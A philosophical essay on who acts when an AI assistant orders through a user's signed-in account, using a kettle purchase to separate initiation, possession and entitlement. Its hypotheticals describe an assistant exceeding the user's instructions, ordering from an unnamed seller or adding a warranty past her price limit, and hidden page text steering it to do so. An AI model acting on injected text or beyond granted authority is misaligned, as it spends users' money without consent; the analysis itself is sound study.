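# Whose act is it when an AI system uses a person's credentials? Initiation, possession and entitlement

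## What is in question when an AI system acts through a person's account?

An AI system, or assistant, is an AI model together with tools that let it act on other computers, such as a web browser or a payment function. People increasingly give these systems tasks that run through their own accounts. Someone asks in ordinary language for a restaurant table or a week's groceries, and the system enters the website as that person. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a Google help page, explains that the assistant Gemini can reach the same sites as the user, including those where the user has signed in. The website then records the operation under the user's name, though the user may not have watched it happen.

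When an AI system performs an operation through a person's account, it is hard to say whose act it was, mostly because the question combines three others that usually have the same answer: who brought the operation about, who held the means of doing it, and who had the right to have it done. The answers can differ even in a small purchase. Ana tells an assistant to buy a kettle for at most $40. The assistant opens a shop's website in her browser, where she is already logged in, chooses a kettle at $38 and orders it.

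### How a request turns into an order

The model at the centre of an assistant takes in text and pictures and produces text. It cannot click on anything itself, but some of its text names an operation for another program to carry out. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who want the company's model Claude to work a desktop computer, describes the process. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of available operations. The current version has 17, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a point on the screen and typing. The model replies with an operation and its details, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top. The program performs the click and sends back the result, usually with a new screenshot, and the model replies with the next operation. The cycle repeats until the model answers without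 requesting another operation or the program reaches a cap on the number of rounds.

For the kettle, that means clicking in the search box, typing a word, looking at the results, scrolling, opening a product page and pressing the button that places the order. Ana didn't ask for any of these steps individually. Each step reaches the shop only through the second program, so whoever runs that program can inspect a step and refuse it. Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before every operation, because the model can send several requests at once and one batch may complete a whole transaction.

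According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT also reads the screen, clicks and types, and it can fill in a form on a site where the user has already signed in. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a second method that needs no clicking, in which the assistant uses tools provided by the website itself, such as one that updates a shopping cart. These tools also run in the user's signed-in session, but the website has decided in advance which operations are available.

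By either route, the shop has to know whose order it is taking. It relies on a credential, which is whatever a computer accepts as proof of who is asking, such as a password. (Other senses of the word, listed in *B.2 Terminology* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), range from an ambassador's letter of introduction to a data record that ties a person to a means of proving identity.) Once Ana has typed her password, the shop gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request, and the shop does not ask for the password again while this login session lasts. Whoever has the cookie can get into the account without the password or a second factor such as a code from a phone, a point that Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* makes about OpenAI's browser.

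Products differ in where the credential is kept. Gemini can work in the user's own browser, using sessions that are already open, and with the user's permission Google's password manager will sign Gemini in to other sites without sharing the password with it. OpenAI runs a browser on a remote computer, so the work can continue after the user has shut the laptop. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the user types the password into a form the model cannot see, and that the session then stays on the remote computer for later tasks until it expires. Anthropic tells developers whose model needs to log in to put the username and password in the prompt itself. It also warns that logins increase the risk from prompt injection, in which a third party places text in material an AI system reads and the system treats that text as an instruction.

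So asking whether the assistant knew Ana's password is not much use. In Google's and OpenAI's consumer products, the assistant normally doesn't know it, and the order still goes out as hers.

### Four candidates

The obvious candidate is the user, Ana. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, who may be a person or another AI system. A person can meet this definition by making a request and doing nothing else. The paper also distinguishes five roles a user may have, which range from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An operator makes most of the decisions while the software helps on demand. Ana might have watched the assistant work and picked the kettle from a shortlist, or she might have gone out for the afternoon and left the choice to the assistant.

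The model is also involved, because its output selected the particular kettle that arrived. Ana had not mentioned that kettle in her request.

The provider is the company that builds or runs the AI system. Feng and colleagues argue that the degree of user involvement is a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the software is. If so, the provider contributes to every order, because it decided when the assistant would stop and ask. OpenAI designs its cloud browser to ask for confirmation before a payment. Google says that Gemini may hand the final step of a financial transaction back to the user, but warns that it might complete a purchase without the user's permission. A provider may also keep the user's session on its own machines, as OpenAI does.

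The last candidate is the platform, the service on which the act takes effect. An order is a change that the shop's computers make to the shop's records. The shop can also decline to make that change. OpenAI notes that each website decides whether to admit the cloud browser. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) works with a triad of user, AI system and platform. That is a reasonable simplification for a paper about whether platforms may shut assistants out. But the question of whose act it was requires treating the provider separately from the AI system, because the provider, unlike the model, can own the computer that holds Ana's session.

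Who acted is also a separate question from who pays. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, on the same page that warns about purchases without permission. Together, the two statements assign the cost to the user without implying that the user made the purchase.

### Agent, control, authorization

Much of the confusion comes from three words that people in different fields use for different things.

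The first is "agent", the industry's usual term for these systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) shows how widely its meanings differ. One main view in philosophy holds that an agent acts with intentions that rest on beliefs and desires. A rival view also counts spontaneous acts, such as jumping up to dance, and a third distinguishes the kind of agency that involves reflecting on one's own desires. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, within a certain scope and under duties such as loyalty. Computer scientists often start from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, a definition that includes thermostats. Someone who says that "the agent bought the kettle" could therefore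 mean that software placed the order, that it stood in for Ana, or that it intended to buy a kettle, and the first can be true while the other two are false. It is clearer to call the software an "AI system" or "assistant" and the legal role "representative", and to keep "agent" for the philosophical question of who or what performs an act.

"Control" is harder to define because its senses are closer together. When Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an AI system's autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, they mean causal control, in which someone's instruction determines what happens. NIST's *Glossary* defines possession and control of an authenticator (a password or a security key, for example) as the ability to activate and use it. This is only technical control, since a thief with the password has it too. Google's assurance to users that they are in control also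 refers to technical control, since it offers them a button that stops the task and another that takes it over. People also use "control" to mean normative control, the right to decide what happens to something. Ana keeps that right over her account on the day she forgets her password.

NIST's *authorization*, an entry in its online collection of security terms, gives about a dozen definitions from US government publications, including its own. In some of them authorization is a right or permission; in others it is the act of granting one, the process of checking whether a request has approval, or a senior official's decision to accept the risks of running a system. The entry lists "access control" as a synonym. In the *Glossary*, to authorize is to decide to grant access, and typically a computer makes that decision automatically. In that sense the shop authorizes any order that arrives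 with a valid session, even one Ana would strongly object to. It helps to distinguish access permission, which is what a computer will let the holder of a credential do, from authority, which is the power to act for someone else because that person has conferred it. Authority may be much narrower than access permission. For example, Ana's session would let an assistant buy a refrigerator even if she never gave it the authority to.

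### Three questions about one kettle

Each of the three senses of control raises its own question. To initiate an act is to settle, by intention or instruction, that an act of a certain description happens. To possess the means is to be actually able to perform, block or stop the operation, usually by holding a credential. To be entitled is to have the right to perform the act or to have it performed.

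Ana initiated the order. She told the assistant to buy a kettle for no more than $40, and it bought one within that limit. She possessed the means to place the order, since the session was in her own browser and she could have ordered by hand or closed the window halfway through. (The assistant could also operate the session, but only while she left it running.) She was entitled to place the order because the account and the money are hers and, in this version of the story, the shop has no rule against assistants. Ana is the answer to all three questions, so asking them separately seems pedantic here.

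Initiation, possession and entitlement can easily belong to different parties. Suppose Ana had asked only for a comparison of kettles, and text that a seller had hidden in a product page led the assistant to order one. The seller initiated the order, through Ana's session and on an account that only she had the right to use. Suppose instead that she gave the original instruction but her session was on the provider's remote computer. The provider would hold the means of placing the order, and Ana could reach them only through the provider. Or suppose the account is in Ana's name but belongs to her employer and is for stationery. She gives the instruction and has the login, but only her employer has the right to have a kettle bought on the account. In every case, the shop's records can show the same entry, one kettle at $38 from Ana's account.

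### Why the question arises now

Software has placed orders and moved money for decades without raising much question about whose acts these were. A bank's standing order pays the rent while the tenant is asleep, but the tenant fixed the payee, the sum and the date beforehand, leaving the program nothing to choose. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in, South (2025) says that AI systems differ from ordinary software because they decide what to do as they go instead of following predetermined instructions. He adds that a click on a button is a clear grant of intent that an auditor can check later, whereas a free-form request, perhaps with a forwarded email or a photographed invoice attached, leaves the system to work out what the person wants and how far the permission extends. *Delegation Rights* (2026) draws a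 similar line between AI systems that act as proxies inside a person's account and earlier tools such as browser extensions, which typically left the user to decide on and execute each transaction. Pattison and colleagues contrast AI systems with scrapers and other bots that perform one simple function. They date the practical change to late 2025, when models became able to carry out web tasks that had been out of reach, and whether they should do so began to matter in practice.

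The institutions that set the rules for digital identity are still asking how to handle AI systems that act for people. In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked for public comment on how to handle authority in "on behalf of" cases, how an AI system might prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie that action back to a person's authorization. South reports that websites often cannot tell an AI system's actions apart from the user's own, which leaves no record of a separate AI action to tie back to that authorization.

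Companies have started to build two different answers into their payment products. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before the assistant pays, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. A substitute payment credential then hides the real card number from both the assistant and the seller. This more or less restores the click, because Ana would have seen the $38 kettle and approved it. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), the plan that Visa and OpenAI announced in June would instead let users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval rules, so that purchases could eventually go through without a manual checkout each time. Ana's $40 was a limit of this sort, and the assistant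 chose a kettle within it that she had never seen.

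## What makes an event someone's act, and who initiated it?

Ana's kettle arrives from a seller she has never heard of. A friend asks why she bought a kettle, and she says the old one leaks. Then the friend asks why she bought it from that seller, and Ana says she didn't know she had. Both questions are about the same order, but she can give a reason only for buying a kettle.

Anscombe (1957) proposed more or less this test in *Intention*. An action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully reply "I was not aware I was doing that." One action has many true descriptions, so it can pass the test under one and fail it under another. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, an online essay with extracts from the book, includes her example of a man sawing a plank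 who may not know that the plank is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

Her best-known example is a man pumping water into the tank of a house. Someone has contaminated the source and told him so, so by moving his arm he also poisons the people who live there. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks rhythmically. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping, and if they ask why he is pumping, that he is filling the tank. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains, such answers are often further descriptions of the same action, and a series of them reveals an order among the descriptions. The shadow and the clicking are not part of this series.

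Ana's series is short. She typed a message to get a kettle ordered, to replace the one that leaks. The order is intentionally hers under the descriptions "ordering a kettle" and "spending up to $40 on a kettle". She also bought from seller S and raised the shop's sales by $38, but the order is not intentional under those descriptions, as with the rhythm of the pump.

Knowing about an effect doesn't put it in the series. Anscombe considers a pumper who knows that the water is poisoned and says he didn't care about that, he was only doing his job. His answer gives no reason for the poisoning, so if it is true, he doesn't poison anyone intentionally. (She goes on to ask whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by what he says about them.)

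### From intention to agency

Donald Davidson used the same idea to say who acted. In "Agency" (1971, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), he counts a person as the agent of an event if what the person did was intentional under some description. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain. That man is Polonius, whom Hamlet does not intend to kill, but killing Polonius is still Hamlet's act because there is only one killing. The description therefore affects whether an act is intentional but not whose act it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many other philosophers accept a conceptual tie of this kind between action and intention.

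Davidson distinguishes three ways a person can spill coffee. The person can spill it on purpose. The person can also tip out a cup on purpose, believing it holds tea, in which case spilling the coffee is the person's act but not an intentional one. Or someone else can jiggle the person's hand, in which case the spill isn't the person's act at all. Ana's order for the kettle resembles the first case. If she tells the assistant to reorder the last item on a list, thinking it is the kettle when it is a toaster, her order resembles the second case, and she has ordered a toaster by mistake.

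Davidson's view complicates the question of which event is Ana's act. He held that all our actions are movements of our own bodies, in a broad sense of "movement" that includes standing still. Suppose a queen pours poison into a king's ear and he dies later. Her moving her hand was her killing him, because it caused his death and she had nothing further to do. In the same way, Ana's ordering the kettle was her sending the message, and she had finished acting before the assistant opened the shop's website. The order the shop recorded some minutes later was a separate event, an effect of what she did. Calling that order hers describes her own action by its effect.

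The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this flexibility the accordion effect. A man moves his finger, flicks a switch, lights up a room and alerts a prowler, and we can attribute each of these to him. Feinberg wrote as though the action stretched to include its effects, but Davidson replied that only the description stretches. They would therefore disagree about when Ana stopped acting, though not about whether she ordered a kettle. Only the first movement has to be intentional for the accordion effect to apply. If a naval officer presses a button to call for tea and the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, he sank the ship, but not if a wave threw him against the button.

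Davidson's criterion is too broad for deciding who initiated an order. Suppose again that Ana asks the assistant only to compare kettles, and text that a seller has hidden in a page leads it to order one. Like the officer, she did something intentionally, and it caused an order. Davidson's criterion therefore makes her the agent of her message under any true description, including "causing a kettle to be ordered". But to initiate the order, she would have had to settle that a kettle would be ordered, and she had settled only that she would see a comparison. Her case also partly resembles the jiggled hand, since another party's purpose came between her message and the order.

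Davidson wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In Ana's case, much of what followed her own movements depended on a model, which chose the kettle.

### The details Ana left open

Michael Bratman's account of intention, from the 1980s, helps explain the choosing. It treats intentions as plans, which usually start out partial. Someone who decides on Monday to visit a friend on Friday can pick the train later, but the plan already rules out dinner at home that day. Ana's instruction likewise settled the kind of product and the maximum price. It ruled out a $45 kettle but left the seller, colour and wattage open. Her case is unusual because she didn't fill in these details herself.

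Ana can still have ordered the kettle that came, because an intention can leave its means open and still be fully carried out. Di Nucci makes this point in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* about a shooter who intends to kill. There are many ways to shoot someone dead, and a philosopher who writes one of them into the intention has changed the intention. Ana had no intention concerning the $38 kettle in particular, and she didn't need one, just as a shopper who takes a carton of milk off the shelf doesn't need a reason for taking that carton.

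An instruction can leave a detail open without leaving room for additions. The assistant had to buy a kettle of some colour, but buying a kettle didn't require buying a toaster. In an example of Anscombe's, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the record. Ana's instruction works like the man's list and the assistant's report of what it bought works like the detective's, so accurately reporting a toaster doesn't make it something she ordered.

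A person whose credentials an AI system uses may not have watched it act. Anscombe discusses a man who directs a project without seeing it, and who knows what is being done because he gave the orders. She recognized the difficulty of explaining how this can be knowledge if nobody carries out the orders. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney raise a further difficulty for people who use AI systems. In their example, a man drawing a robot lets an AI tool produce the arm. When asked why he shaded it that way, he can only say that this is how the tool did it. A sailor who doesn't know the reason for an order can defer to the captain, who does. Zhang and Varshney argue that an AI system can't take the captain's place, because it lacks the consciousness needed to give and receive reasons.

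That last step is contestable, but Ana's case doesn't depend on it. If they are right, perhaps nobody can say why the assistant chose this kettle over one at $36. Ana can still say why she wanted a kettle, just as the man can still say why he is drawing a robot. She can't explain the choice of this particular kettle, but she had left that detail open.

### Right result, wrong route

A result that matches someone's intention is not always that person's doing. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson imagines a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of a second man on his rope. The climber realizes that he could loosen his hold, and this thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his hold and also caused it to loosen, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson also tells a story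 of Daniel Bennett's in which the deviation comes after the man acts. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

The causes must evidently work in the right way, but Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* argues that his pessimism contains a real insight. So it would be rash to promise a complete rule for AI systems, though some cases are clear enough without one.

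A purchase can work like the pigs example. Ana asks her assistant for a kettle at no more than $40. The first page it opens contains hidden text telling AI systems to order seller S's $38 kettle, whatever the user wants, and the assistant orders it. The kettle fits Ana's instruction, and her request helped cause the order, since without it the assistant would not have been on the page. But the match is luck, because she would have got the same kettle if she had asked for a toaster and the assistant had come across the same page.

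In 1979 Christopher Peacocke devised a case that challenges a natural further condition on action, that what happens must be sensitive to what the person intended. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention directly from the patient's brain and then deliberately stimulates the patient's nerves to produce the intended arm movement. The movement tracks the intention very closely, but it also depends on another person's decision to go along with it, and it is doubtful whether the patient moved the arm. John Bishop later called such causal chains "heteromesial", from the Greek for "other" and "middle".

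Ana's ordinary order is similar in that she forms an intention, and something else interprets it and produces the result. If that were enough to cancel her agency, nobody could order anything through an assistant or a human secretary.

There are two differences, I think it fair to say on the cases themselves, that save the ordinary order.

The patient has lost control of a basic action, meaning one that people do without first doing anything else, whereas Ana typed her message with her own fingers. She was also counting on the assistant, and nothing suggests that the patient was counting on the neurophysiologist.

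Counting on an intermediary doesn't always make the result intentional. Di Nucci admits that intuitions may differ about a shooter who actually planned on the pigs, and falls back on a constraint that several philosophers accept in some form, that people can't intend what they believe they won't achieve. A beginner who hits a hole-in-one was trying to, but didn't do it intentionally. Likewise, if Ana's assistant bought the right thing only one time in a hundred, she wouldn't have bought her kettle intentionally. But if the assistant is reasonably reliable and its choice responds to what she asked for, the purchase is her act even though the model chose the kettle.

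Ordinary verbs partly reflect this. Davidson notes that if Jones intentionally causes Smith to intentionally shoot Clifford, we won't conclude that Jones shot Clifford, though we may say that Jones killed him. Similarly, Ana ordered the kettle, even though she didn't click the button that placed the order.

In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré described a stricter legal test for second agents, under which a later act normally breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm if the later act is free, deliberate and informed. Feinberg, who criticized the idea, called it the voluntary intervention principle. It is awkward to apply to hidden text because the seller wrote the text before Ana made her request, so the last human act was hers. But she didn't know about the text, and an uninformed act doesn't break the link, just as a person who unknowingly drinks from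 a poisoned cup doesn't become the killer in place of the poisoner.

The model's step came later still. It could count as a voluntary intervention only if the model can act voluntarily, and Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, argues that we must settle whether an artificial system can act at all before asking which of its outputs are actions. Even if the model can act voluntarily, the seller might still be responsible. Blomberg argues that a person can be fully blameworthy for another's free and intentional act simply by intentionally creating the conditions that cause it. This claim is about moral responsibility, and Blomberg allows that others may share the blame, but it counts against the idea that a second agent's act always relieves the first of responsibility.

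### A user who could have stopped it

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), which Di Nucci quotes at length, Harry Frankfurt argues that a movement is an action because the person guides it while it happens, not because of what caused it. A person can guide a movement without doing anything. For example, a driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. The driver is still guiding the car if he is prepared to intervene and in a position to do so more or less effectively.

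This view handles the deviant chains well. The climber doesn't control his hands when they slip, and nobody controls the herd of wild pigs. Di Nucci takes our reaction to these cases as evidence that control is what matters.

Now suppose Ana is at her desk with a stop button within reach, like the one Google gives its users. The assistant puts the kettle in the basket, and she likes it and doesn't intervene. She is in the same position as the driver. Suppose she then sees a toaster appear in the basket because of some hidden text, understands what has happened, has time to stop it and lets it through. On Frankfurt's view, buying the toaster is her act as well, whatever started the process. That seems right, but someone who puts intention first can agree, because by then she has decided to let the purchase go ahead.

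However, being at the screen is not enough for Ana to guide the purchase. If the AI system fills the basket and pays in one batch of operations, which Anthropic warns is possible, she can no more guide it from her desk than she could from the cinema.

The cinema is the harder case for Frankfurt, because Ana can't intervene while she is out, yet the order still seems to be hers. Frankfurt counts behaviour as purposive when something stands ready to compensate for whatever would throw it off course. During this run, the assistant does this by picking another kettle if the first is sold out. Frankfurt also distinguishes guidance by the person from guidance by a mechanism that we can't identify with the person. On this view, Ana doesn't guide the run. A defender could say that she guided it in advance by setting a price limit, but that brings back the causal history that Frankfurt wanted to do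 without.

The guidance view also counts too many parties as agents. Di Nucci imagines that Ian shoots at Jen while an invisible superhero stands by, ready to steer the bullet if it strays. If the superhero does steer it, Di Nucci holds, the superhero killed Jen and Ian didn't. If the shot needs no help, perhaps both had guidance and both killed her. By the same reasoning, a provider that monitors Ana's session and is ready to correct the run would have ordered the kettle along with her. In another paper, Di Nucci argues that the guidance view conflicts with Frankfurt's own 1969 example, in which someone stands ready to force another person's choice but never has to. If standing ready amounts to guidance, the person standing ready is no longer a mere bystander.

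In these cases, guidance depends mostly on who could have stopped or changed the run. That depends on who possessed the means to do so, and a provider can possess the means to stop an order it did nothing to initiate.

### The $12 warranty

Finally, suppose the assistant buys the kettle as asked and adds a $12 warranty in the same checkout. The total is $50, which is $10 over Ana's limit. The seller had put text on the product page, hidden from human readers, telling AI systems to add the warranty. This kind of prompt injection is possible because the model receives both Ana's request and the page's text as input and has to work out which to follow.

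A theory of causation might be expected to say who brought the warranty about. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal one, which Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out and extend. It represents a situation by variables, with equations that say how each depends on the others. Roughly, one event is a cause of another under these conditions:

- Both events happened.
- There is some setting of the other variables, possibly different from the actual one, under which the second event would not have happened without the first. Under that setting the second event must still happen if the first does, even when variables on the path between them go back to their actual values.
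- The cause contains nothing superfluous. If Suzy throws a rock and sneezes, and the rock breaks a bottle, the sneeze is not part of the cause.

The second condition allows changed settings to handle cases with more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, but it would be odd to say that no vote was a cause. If five of the voters had switched, each of the other six votes would have been decisive. Chockler and Halpern use this to define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. Each vote in the 11–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, compared with 1 for each winning vote in a 6–5 election.

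For the warranty, let R be 1 if Ana asks for a kettle, T be 1 if the page contains the injected text, and W be 1 if the assistant buys the warranty. In the simplest version, W is 1 only if R and T are both 1, because the assistant would not have been shopping without the request and would have bought only the kettle without the text. Changing R alone to 0 makes W 0, so k is 0 and the request scores 1. The same is true of T, so the text also scores 1.

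In a second version, either the request or the text would have been enough to produce the warranty. The assistant was already reading the page for a comparison Ana had asked for earlier, so the text would have triggered the warranty purchase even without her request to buy. Her request would also have been enough without the text, because this assistant adds a warranty to every appliance it buys. Changing R alone therefore leaves W at 1. The warranty depends on the request only after one other change, removing the text, so k is 1 and the request scores 1/2, as does the text.

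Either way, the request and the text are tied. The second version can break the tie if one cause operates first. For example, the text might make the assistant add the warranty on the product page, so that at checkout the assistant finds one in the basket and doesn't add another. With variables for these two steps, the text is a cause and the request is not, just as Suzy's rock breaks the bottle if it arrives before Billy's. But this result depends on the timing of the steps. If the assistant's habit had operated first, the request would have been the cause instead of the text, even though Ana and the seller would have been trying to do the same things.

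The first version is probably the more realistic one, and it gets worse as we add detail. The warranty also depended on Ana's login session, the provider's release of this model and the shop's acceptance of the order. Each of these scores 1. Adding causes doesn't reduce anyone's score, because the scores are not shares of a fixed total.

These scores also belong to events, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out. The same paper reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how people assign responsibility to members of a group. People may well single out the hidden text as "the" cause because it is the abnormal element, and Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reviews a refined definition that allows for normality. But the original measure ignores intentions by design, as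 Chockler and Halpern say.

They do take account of what people believe, through a separate measure called the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility a person should expect an action to have, averaged over the situations the person considers possible beforehand. In the first version, if Ana thought there was one chance in a thousand that her request would meet a text that worked, her degree of blame is 1/1000. If the seller expected the text to work on one assistant in three, the seller's degree of blame is 1/3 for a shopper who sends an assistant to that page. This separates the two people considerably better than the degree of responsibility, which is the same for both.

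But if the provider had tested its model on that page before releasing it and found the same rate of one in three, its degree of blame for such a shopper's warranty would also be 1/3. Unlike the seller, the provider wasn't trying to sell warranties. Its position is closer to that of Anscombe's pumper, who knows about the poison and is only doing his job, though that may be a poor defence.

The scores leave out intention, which helps identify who initiated each purchase. If asked why she bought the warranty, Ana can truthfully say she didn't know she had. The assistant bought it because the seller wanted the $12 and wrote the text to get it. So Ana initiated the purchase of the kettle and the seller initiated the purchase of the warranty, although the shop processed them as one order. The question of who initiated "the order" has no single answer here unless we say under which description.

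The line between injected text and ordinary salesmanship won't always be this clear. If the page had said that this kettle often fails in its second year, and the assistant had weighed that while trying to do what Ana wanted, the seller would have influenced the purchase without replacing her purpose with its own, though buying the warranty would still have broken her price limit.

Perhaps nobody wrote any text, and the assistant added the warranty because it misread Ana's request. Then neither Ana nor a seller settled that anyone would buy one. Davidson counts a human clerk's misreading of an order as the clerk's own act, because the clerk was intentionally interpreting the order. That reasoning applies to the assistant only if the model, too, was intentionally doing something. If it wasn't, the warranty purchase had no initiator, although it had many causes.

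## Is the AI system a tool, a representative or an agent in its own right?

If a human clerk misreads Ana's order, the misreading is the clerk's act. Whether the same is true of an AI system depends on whether it is a tool she uses, a representative she acts through, or an agent in its own right. The distinction makes little difference for most purchases, so a more useful example is one where the assistant does something Ana didn't ask for.

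Suppose Ana finds a kettle for $38 from seller A, one of several sellers on the shop's website. She tells the assistant to buy it from seller A for no more than $40. Seller A has run out by the time the assistant reaches the checkout, so the assistant orders the same kettle from seller B for $39 without asking her. The page contains no hidden text. Ana gets the kettle she wanted at a price she had accepted, but not from the seller she named.

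### Buying with a tool

In a comment, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the US law on acting through others, describes computer programs as currently being instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them. A program therefore can't be a representative in the legal sense. The Restatement's definition of representation supports this conclusion, because it requires one person to agree that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other to agree to do so.

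Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also regard current AI systems as tools. They argue that software can't consent to a relationship with its user. It also can't worry about losing its pay or having to cover a loss, and the law relies on such worries to keep human representatives in line. (The phrase "tool, not a person" comes from the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over a shopping assistant.)

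If the AI system is a tool, Ana bought from seller B herself. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, observes that you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it. You can butter it with a knife, because an act done with a tool is still the user's, including the parts that go wrong. Ana would be like someone who tips out coffee thinking it is tea. Buying from seller B was her act, but she didn't do it intentionally under that description.

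An advantage of the tool view is that there is always someone who performed the act, and nobody has to find out what goes on inside a model. But it treats very different results alike: if the assistant had bought a toaster from seller B, Ana would have bought a toaster in the same sense. On this view we can still separate the results she intended from those she didn't, but we can't say that the assistant exceeded its authority, because a tool has no authority.

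The usual objection to calling an AI system a tool is that tools don't choose. A knife goes where the hand pushes it, but the assistant chose seller B from what was left on the page. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) explains why people want such systems. A driverless taxi would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action on the way, so the passenger names the destination and the system works out the rest. Even Desai and Riedl accept that older software has a finite set of possible responses, though perhaps one too large to test, while those of a language model seem to have no definite limit.

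But a tool can pick one option from several and still be a tool. When a lottery terminal picks a customer's numbers, the customer has still bought a ticket with those numbers. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes the way a person's beliefs are about things from derived intentionality, which a system has only because people interpret it as being about something. If a model has only derived intentionality, it selected seller B the way the terminal selects numbers, and the objection fails.

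The comparison with the terminal is inexact, because the customer asked the terminal to pick the numbers, whereas Ana had already picked the seller. The important question is how much she left to the assistant, and calling it a tool does not help answer that.

### Buying through a proxy

In philosophical work on proxies, a proxy is someone whose actions, within the authority given, count as those of the person represented, the principal. In 1979 David Copp called the principal's action a secondary action, one we attribute to someone on the basis of what another person did. Garcia-Godinez reports in *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) that, on Copp's account, the proxy's action constitutes the principal's.

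Garcia-Godinez objects that this leaves out one of the two events that make up a proxy action. One party intentionally authorizes the action, and the other intentionally executes it. When a company announces a policy through a spokesperson, the announcement consists of both the company's authorization and the spokesperson's delivery of the message.

These accounts disagree about which act was Ana's ordering of the kettle. For Davidson, she ordered it by sending the message, and the shop's order was an effect of that. For Copp, the assistant's clicks would constitute her ordering it. Garcia-Godinez would count both the message and the clicks, if the assistant can be a proxy at all. If the assistant crashed before checkout, she would have authorized an order without placing one.

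According to Garcia-Godinez, an authorization gives the proxy a power and not merely a permission. A permission removes a constraint on what someone may do, while a power lets the proxy exercise the principal's own capacity to buy, sell or announce something. Suppose Ana lets a neighbour use her account to buy himself a kettle. She has given him permission, and he is the buyer. If she asks him to order one for her, she has given him a power and is herself the buyer, even though he places the order.

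People can pass on only the powers they have. Someone who doesn't own a house can't authorize an estate agent to sell it. For the same reason, Ana can't empower anyone to buy a kettle on her employer's stationery account.

The principal is also the author of the act if the proxy stays within the power granted; otherwise the proxy is. The answer can depend on how the act is described. A company may authorize a spokesperson to announce a new policy without giving her the wording. If she uses derogatory language, the company has still announced the policy, but it may not be the author of her exact words.

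It may still own the announcement. Garcia-Godinez uses "ownership" for a weaker connection, in which someone bears the consequences of conduct without being its author. A dog's owner can be responsible for the damage the dog does, although nobody can authorize a dog to act on their behalf. An employer can be responsible for an employee's negligence, but the negligent conduct remains the employee's. So even if Ana had to pay for the order from seller B, she wouldn't necessarily be its author.

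Ludwig discusses an investor who gives a proxy power of attorney to manage her investments as he thinks best. She counts as buying the stocks he picks, but she doesn't buy those particular stocks intentionally. This case fits Ana's earlier request, which left the choice of seller open. Her new request is harder to interpret.

If she mentioned seller A only because she happened to see the kettle there, the assistant had the power to use another seller if necessary, and she bought from seller B, though not intentionally under that description. If she wanted only seller A, perhaps because it accepts returns, the order went beyond the assistant's power, and she didn't buy from seller B.

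When a principal hasn't given complete instructions, representatives still have actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wishes, given what the principal has conveyed to them, according to the American Law Institute. Desai and Riedl give the example of an employer who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant a document that must reach an office about 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The employer says it's urgent and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the US Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had the authority to use the expensive service, because the document was urgent and the employer gave no further direction.

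The switch to seller B cost only a dollar more and stayed within Ana's limit. But Ana named a seller, whereas the employer didn't specify a carrier. The employer was also busy on the phone, while the AI system could have messaged Ana and waited for an answer. A careful human would probably have asked her, unless she needed the kettle urgently. On these facts the switch looks unauthorized, though Ana could have authorized it by adding "or anyone else" to her instruction.

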